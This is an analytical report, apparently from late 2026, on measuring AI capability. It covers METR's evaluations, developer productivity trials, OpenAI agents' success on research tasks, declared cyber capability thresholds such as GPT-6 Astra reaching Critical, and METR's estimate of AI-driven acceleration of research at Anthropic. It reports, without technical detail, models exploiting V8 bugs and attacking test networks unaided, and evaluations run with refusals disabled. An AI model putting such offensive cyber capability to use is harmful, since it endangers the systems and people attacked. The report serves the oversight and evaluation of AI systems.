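Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's report that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

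Both statements could be true if the bar is minimum competence, because a design could be coherent and workable but add nothing to the tests METR already has. If the bar is that a design is good enough to use, the first statement is too strong, at least for the newest models. On either reading, models have improved at designing evaluations, but the best are only around the passing mark.

Models did worse than people on the task of scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a similar task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, two months earlier when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. That task uses a published dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

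When people have already rated a set of arguments, a model's ratings of them are much easier to grade than an evaluation it designs, because a program can compare the two sets of scores. But the comparison measures agreement with the raters. If two careful people often disagree about an argument, a model can't match both, and a low score might partly reflect their disagreement. Comparing the model with a person who rates the same arguments gives a realistic standard when perfect agreement is impossible.

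Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short. He thinks a fuller understanding will require much more work. The results support the view that models are weaker at judgement than at programming, but two kinds of task are too few to measure how large the gap is or how fast it is changing.

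### Do developers get more done?

A more direct test of usefulness is to compare people's work with and without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of this kind with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

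The developers, who were experts working in their own code, took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be faster, and even afterwards they believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. METR puts the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, so a model that could complete many hour-long test tasks alone did not, on average, help these developers. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result no longer describes current ones.

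METR's follow-up trial was harder to interpret because developers withheld some of their work and some ran several agents at once, according to METR's progress report. For example, if a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving would be about 8%. Running several agents at once causes a different error, because the time between starting and finishing one task includes time the developer spent on others.

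Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion from February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025. METR considered its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It based its conclusion partly on conversations with participants, who had misjudged their own speed in the first trial.

METR has since tried a design that avoids both problems. *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, describes a pilot from November 2026. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing model. Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and time spent waiting for an agent didn't count. But the pilot compares two models, so it can't show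 how much either adds to working without AI. The task also has a fixed goal and a measurable result, like a benchmark task.

In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. This doesn't mean the developers produced twice as much useful software, because a pull request can contain a major feature or a corrected spelling, and someone still has to review it.

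The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of making a release. Suppose coding takes 36 of the 100 hours needed for a release. If developers code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the release takes about 77 hours, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Another possible reason is that some of the extra code wasn't needed. In either case, the number of releases is better evidence of productivity than the amount of code.

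### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its staff give to agents. These tasks are closer to real work than benchmark tasks because someone wanted the result. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that the pace of research would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

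In its November update, OpenAI estimated that success on two- to four-hour tasks had doubled since March, to 46%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
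| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives agents' success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis tasks and 43% for tasks involving research infrastructure. Communication had the highest rate even though code is usually easier to check automatically than a written explanation, possibly because the communication tasks were shorter or because staff accepted a rough answer more readily than faulty code. Comparisons across categories are therefore weak evidence about which kinds of work are hardest for the models.

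TechRadar reports that assignments agents appeared to have completed sometimes needed substantial correction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that needed close review before anyone ran it on a larger scale.

Staff still value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some of those working on GPT-6.2 Astra's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Agents therefore seem to be useful well before they can work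 alone, but the developer trial is a reason not to use these opinions to estimate time saved.

According to OpenAI's spending figures, the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. But these figures measure how much researchers used agents, so an agent that runs for hours and fails counts as much as one that succeeds.

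### Why the rates may rise without better models

OpenAI warns that part of the increase in success may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code for finished models, in both March and October. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half of them over that period, the overall success rate rises from about 36% to 52%, although the agents have not improved at either kind of task.

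Success rates can also understate improvement. As agents become more capable, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same estimated length. People may also learn to write clearer instructions or provide missing information sooner, so some of the agents' added usefulness in practice would come from the people using them.

A fixed benchmark avoids these problems because its tasks stay the same, but those tasks can stop reflecting the work people currently need done. To make a fixed benchmark from real work, a company could save a sample of tasks from March, with the original code and instructions, and give them to the October models. The difference in success would then come from the models and their scaffolds. But old tasks might leak into training data, and an evaluator would still need a fair way to judge open-ended results.

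### Naam's comparison with the horizon charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam makes the sharpest criticism based on this kind of data. He estimates that agents complete 80% of real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Google published data for only one period, so its figure can't show a trend.

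Naam compares these figures with 80% time horizons inferred from scores on Epoch AI's index. The inferred horizons are about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. He also calculates that the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap was expected, because METR's testers are new to each project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If a factor of ten applied at both companies, the remaining gap would be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

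The inferred horizons add another uncertainty, because nobody measured them by running the models on METR's suite. Naam gives a measured 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times OpenAI's figure. That comparison is also imperfect, because it involves different models, and by October OpenAI's agents were probably more capable than Mythos Preview. Still, it suggests that the gap is real and that its size depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

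AI time horizons could be much shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks and still grow rapidly. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. Horizons on real tasks would grow a hundredfold in a little over two years if they doubled every four months, or in almost four and a half years if they doubled every eight.

The growth rate on real tasks matters more to a long-range forecast than today's gap. If Naam is right that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing more slowly than the charts predict, the gap will widen. For example, if the benchmark horizon doubled every four months and the real one every eight, a 33-fold gap would grow to about 93-fold in a year. But OpenAI's data are weak evidence that progress on real work is slow, because they cover only a few months and the changing mix of tasks affects the horizon's growth rate as well as its level.

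### From a score to hours of work

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability, and that a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects for months or years. A rough calculation shows why the success rate matters. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would take three hours each, 30 hours in total, and gives them all to an agent. The researcher spends 45 minutes per task on instructions and review, and redoes every failed task from the beginning.

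At the 23% success rate that OpenAI estimated for March, the researcher spends 7.5 hours on instructions and review and about 23.1 hours redoing failed tasks, for a total of 30.6 hours, slightly more than without the agent. At October's 46%, redoing the failures takes 16.2 hours and the total falls to 23.7, so an agent that completes almost half of the tasks saves only 21% of the time. The saving would be larger if failed attempts were partly usable, and smaller if the researcher missed some of the mistakes. A benchmark score doesn't include review time or the consequences of missed mistakes, so it can't be converted into hours of labour replaced.

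Rising benchmark scores are better evidence that models are improving at real work than of how fast they are improving. Benchmark scores rose during 2026, and so did success on OpenAI's own tasks and METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations. Each measure has weaknesses, but all three are unlikely to have risen without some real improvement in the models. They can't be combined into a single growth rate because they measure different things over different periods.

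Scores are useful for ranking models when the difference is large and the test resembles the intended work. A model that leads by 20 points on code-repair tests is probably the better choice for repairing code. Scores are much weaker evidence when models are only a few points apart, or when the work is unlike the test, such as choosing research directions. A company deciding between two models with similar scores would learn more by giving both the same sample of its own tasks and recording how long its staff spend on instructions, review and corrections.

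## From test results to declared capability levels

Developers define capability thresholds in words, but tests produce numbers, so someone has to decide which results show that a model has reached a level. The declared level can then determine who may use the model and how closely its developer has to guard it.

### Levels defined in words

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is at High for cybersecurity if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is at Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It is also at Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack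 on hardened targets given only the goal.

No benchmark score corresponds directly to "many" or "hardened". For example, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 bugs in ExploitBench to run its own code, but all 41 are in one program, V8, so the result is strong evidence about V8 and much weaker evidence about "many" systems.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and development. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes it as the point at which AI lets Anthropic make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the test as a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development", which excludes a brief spurt or a doubling caused mainly by hiring or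 more computing power.

The definitions also change, so a statement that a model is below a threshold needs a date. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February and May 2026, one of which revised a threshold. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July.

OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, so an evaluator can test for them by giving the model tasks of that kind. Testing the model alone cannot show whether it meets Anthropic's research threshold, because that threshold concerns how a company's pace changes when its staff use the model.

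### Ruling a level in and ruling it out

One sound demonstration can show that a model has an ability. An agent that breaks into a hardened network unaided has shown that it can do so, even if it fails on other networks. For the demonstration to be sound, the evaluator has to rule out cheating and leaked answers and confirm that the target was as hard as intended. If a capability level refers to "many" systems, however, one success isn't enough to establish it.

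Showing that a model lacks an ability takes more evidence than showing that it has one. The most useful tasks are necessary steps in the dangerous job that are easier than the whole job, because a model that can't do a necessary step can't do the job. The model has to fail these tasks under strong elicitation, with its refusals turned off and a large budget. Even then, zero successes on 20 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% on similar tasks.

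When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5, it judged that the model could not help make novel chemical or biological weapons at the level defined in Anthropic's policy. It based this judgment partly on several weaknesses that the model still had and that the company had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1.

Once a model saturates a test, its score can no longer show that the model is below a given capability level. For example, a developer might decide that a model can't be at High if it solves fewer than half of a set of tasks that are easier than a High-level attack. A model that solves 20% is then below High, but one that solves 95% may or may not be at High, because the tasks are easier than the attack. The developer needs harder tests to find out, and these take time to build.

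In several cases, models seemed to approach a threshold, but it remained unclear whether they had definitely crossed it. Anthropic has called this a "zone of ambiguity". According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, the company had hoped that predefined thresholds would give the whole industry clear points at which to act together.

A developer in this position can treat the model as though it had reached the level. If that is wrong, safeguards will block some legitimate work. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily used a wider safety margin in its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce false alarms.

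### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI took the precautionary approach in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched under the safeguards for High cyber capability. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. The designation is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate an attack on a hardened target.

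On 7 August, OpenAI made the same kind of statement one level higher. It said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at Critical, and it paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it declared that the model had reached Critical. This was a stronger claim, because the August statement would have been true even if Astra was somewhat below Critical. OpenAI still began releasing the model two days after the declaration, but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

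Independent tests better support one of the two routes to Critical, an attack from a goal alone. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy fits that description because AISI told the agent only the objective. It is less clear whether the target was hardened in OpenAI's sense, given the router error, the missing Windows protections and the absence of active defenders.

The evidence is weaker for the route that requires exploits in many hardened systems, because Astra did not succeed against the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

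Either route is enough for Critical, so the declaration is plausible, though the outside evidence doesn't prove it. The same evidence strongly supports a level of at least High for Astra, since High requires automated attacks only on reasonably hardened targets. AISI published its result three months after the declaration, so OpenAI had to decide without it.

### Anthropic's claim to be below its research threshold

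Anthropic argued in its Risk Report of February 2026 that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR objected that a survey of Anthropic's staff had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

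Benzinga (2026) reports that, as of August, Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based evaluations were beginning to saturate and so provided less evidence.

The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind.

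METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

In the system card for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic judged the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. It said external testing was consistent with this.

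METR did some of that testing over 10 business days, using five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. It was trying to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Tests of Opus 5.5 mainly help answer the first question. The second concerns earlier work, done partly with earlier models, so the best evidence is in the company's records. METR also stated that it had not set out to check whether the model complied with any particular threshold.

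### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had already begun to examine those records. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. METR published the results on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them.

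METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect an acceleration, the analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the scores had risen by 10 points a year up to October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

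METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other reasonable choices of data and method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. After combining the index with the rest of its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Staff disagreed, but most of those on the project accepted this estimate of about two.

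When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the benchmarks than other developers' models. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its rapid progress came from a low starting point and may not last.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, for another reason. According to 80,000 Hours, he points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A single jump near the end of a series can make a fitted line steeper even if the pace is the same before and after it.

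Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence that the change was not a single jump. The Indian Express reports that METR saw results for three models whose training had finished between July and October. The newsletter thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time step at Mythos, but that the newer internal models continue the steeper trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responds to Ord differently, saying that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Outsiders can't check this, though it may well be true.

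### Attributing the change to AI

Anthropic's threshold is met only if AI causes the faster pace. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but says this figure is substantially uncertain.

It reached this figure partly by looking at other causes. Anthropic was using more training compute, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

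The timing also suggests a link, since the index began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But a single coincidence is weak evidence, because many other things changed at Anthropic in the same months.

In interviews, researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly as an assistant. They described early signs that it might soon contribute independently to important parts of model training. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

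Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a similar doubt about an earlier estimate. If AI made staff four times as productive in the fullest sense, it would benefit Anthropic as much as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a benefit that large very unlikely.

A high estimate from staff can be compatible with a doubling. Suppose 55% of the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other 45% goes on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. The total time then falls by about half. The polls can't show whether the real split is close to this.

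METR's central estimates also imply that AI alone had not quite doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. If the earlier rate is 1 and the current rate is 2, AI's 80% share of the increase is 0.8. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. For AI alone to double the pace with the same 80% share, the overall rate would have to be about 2.7 times the earlier one. METR considers that possible, so its estimates don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October.

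### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR concludes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

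The full evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that describing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

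This is a reasonable argument against publishing technical details, but a weaker one against showing them to a second outside group under the same confidentiality terms, which would let someone other than METR check the conclusion.

### Who says the threshold has been crossed

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her own reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's formal finding was only that the July models had plausibly crossed it.

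McCandlish did not say in his reply whether Anthropic had crossed it. He promised an analysis of the company's position under its policy within weeks. 80,000 Hours has since reported that Anthropic declares in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it has crossed its own threshold and is evaluating the implications.

According to the same account, Anthropic based the declaration on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast and does not mean that an existing model passed a particular test. It is still significant because a company about to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate a risk, although it may have a legal reason to disclose one.

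The September system card and the later declaration don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic had newer models by November, and in September it had said only that its measures did not show a sustained doubling, which didn't rule one out. But readers of the September card probably would not have expected the company to declare the threshold crossed a few weeks later.

### Self-assessment, short tests and deep access

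Anthropic's case allows a comparison of three kinds of assessment of the same question within a few months.

| | Anthropic's own assessment | METR's test of Opus 5.5 | METR's assessment of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No outside limit | 10 business days of model access | 11 weeks |
| Evidence | All internal data | Mainly results on five tasks | Internal data and about 15 interviews, with a few requests denied |
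| Control over publication | Anthropic decides | METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result | METR wrote the report, and Anthropic could redact non-public information |

Anthropic has the most evidence and the strongest reason to read it favourably. Outside access matters even when a company publishes nothing false. For example, an outsider with only the public version of Anthropic's August report could not have known how close the private estimate was to two.

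An outside evaluator can finish a short test before a release. The test can reveal an ability that the developer missed, but it can't measure how much faster a company is working. If the model does poorly, the evaluator also has little time to find out whether better elicitation would help.

Deep access let METR study Anthropic's actual pace, but Anthropic kept a good deal of control. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic has narrower rights to remove information under the separate arrangement for METR's embedded researchers, described in the first section.

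METR takes no payment for this work and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though developers give it free use of their models. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.
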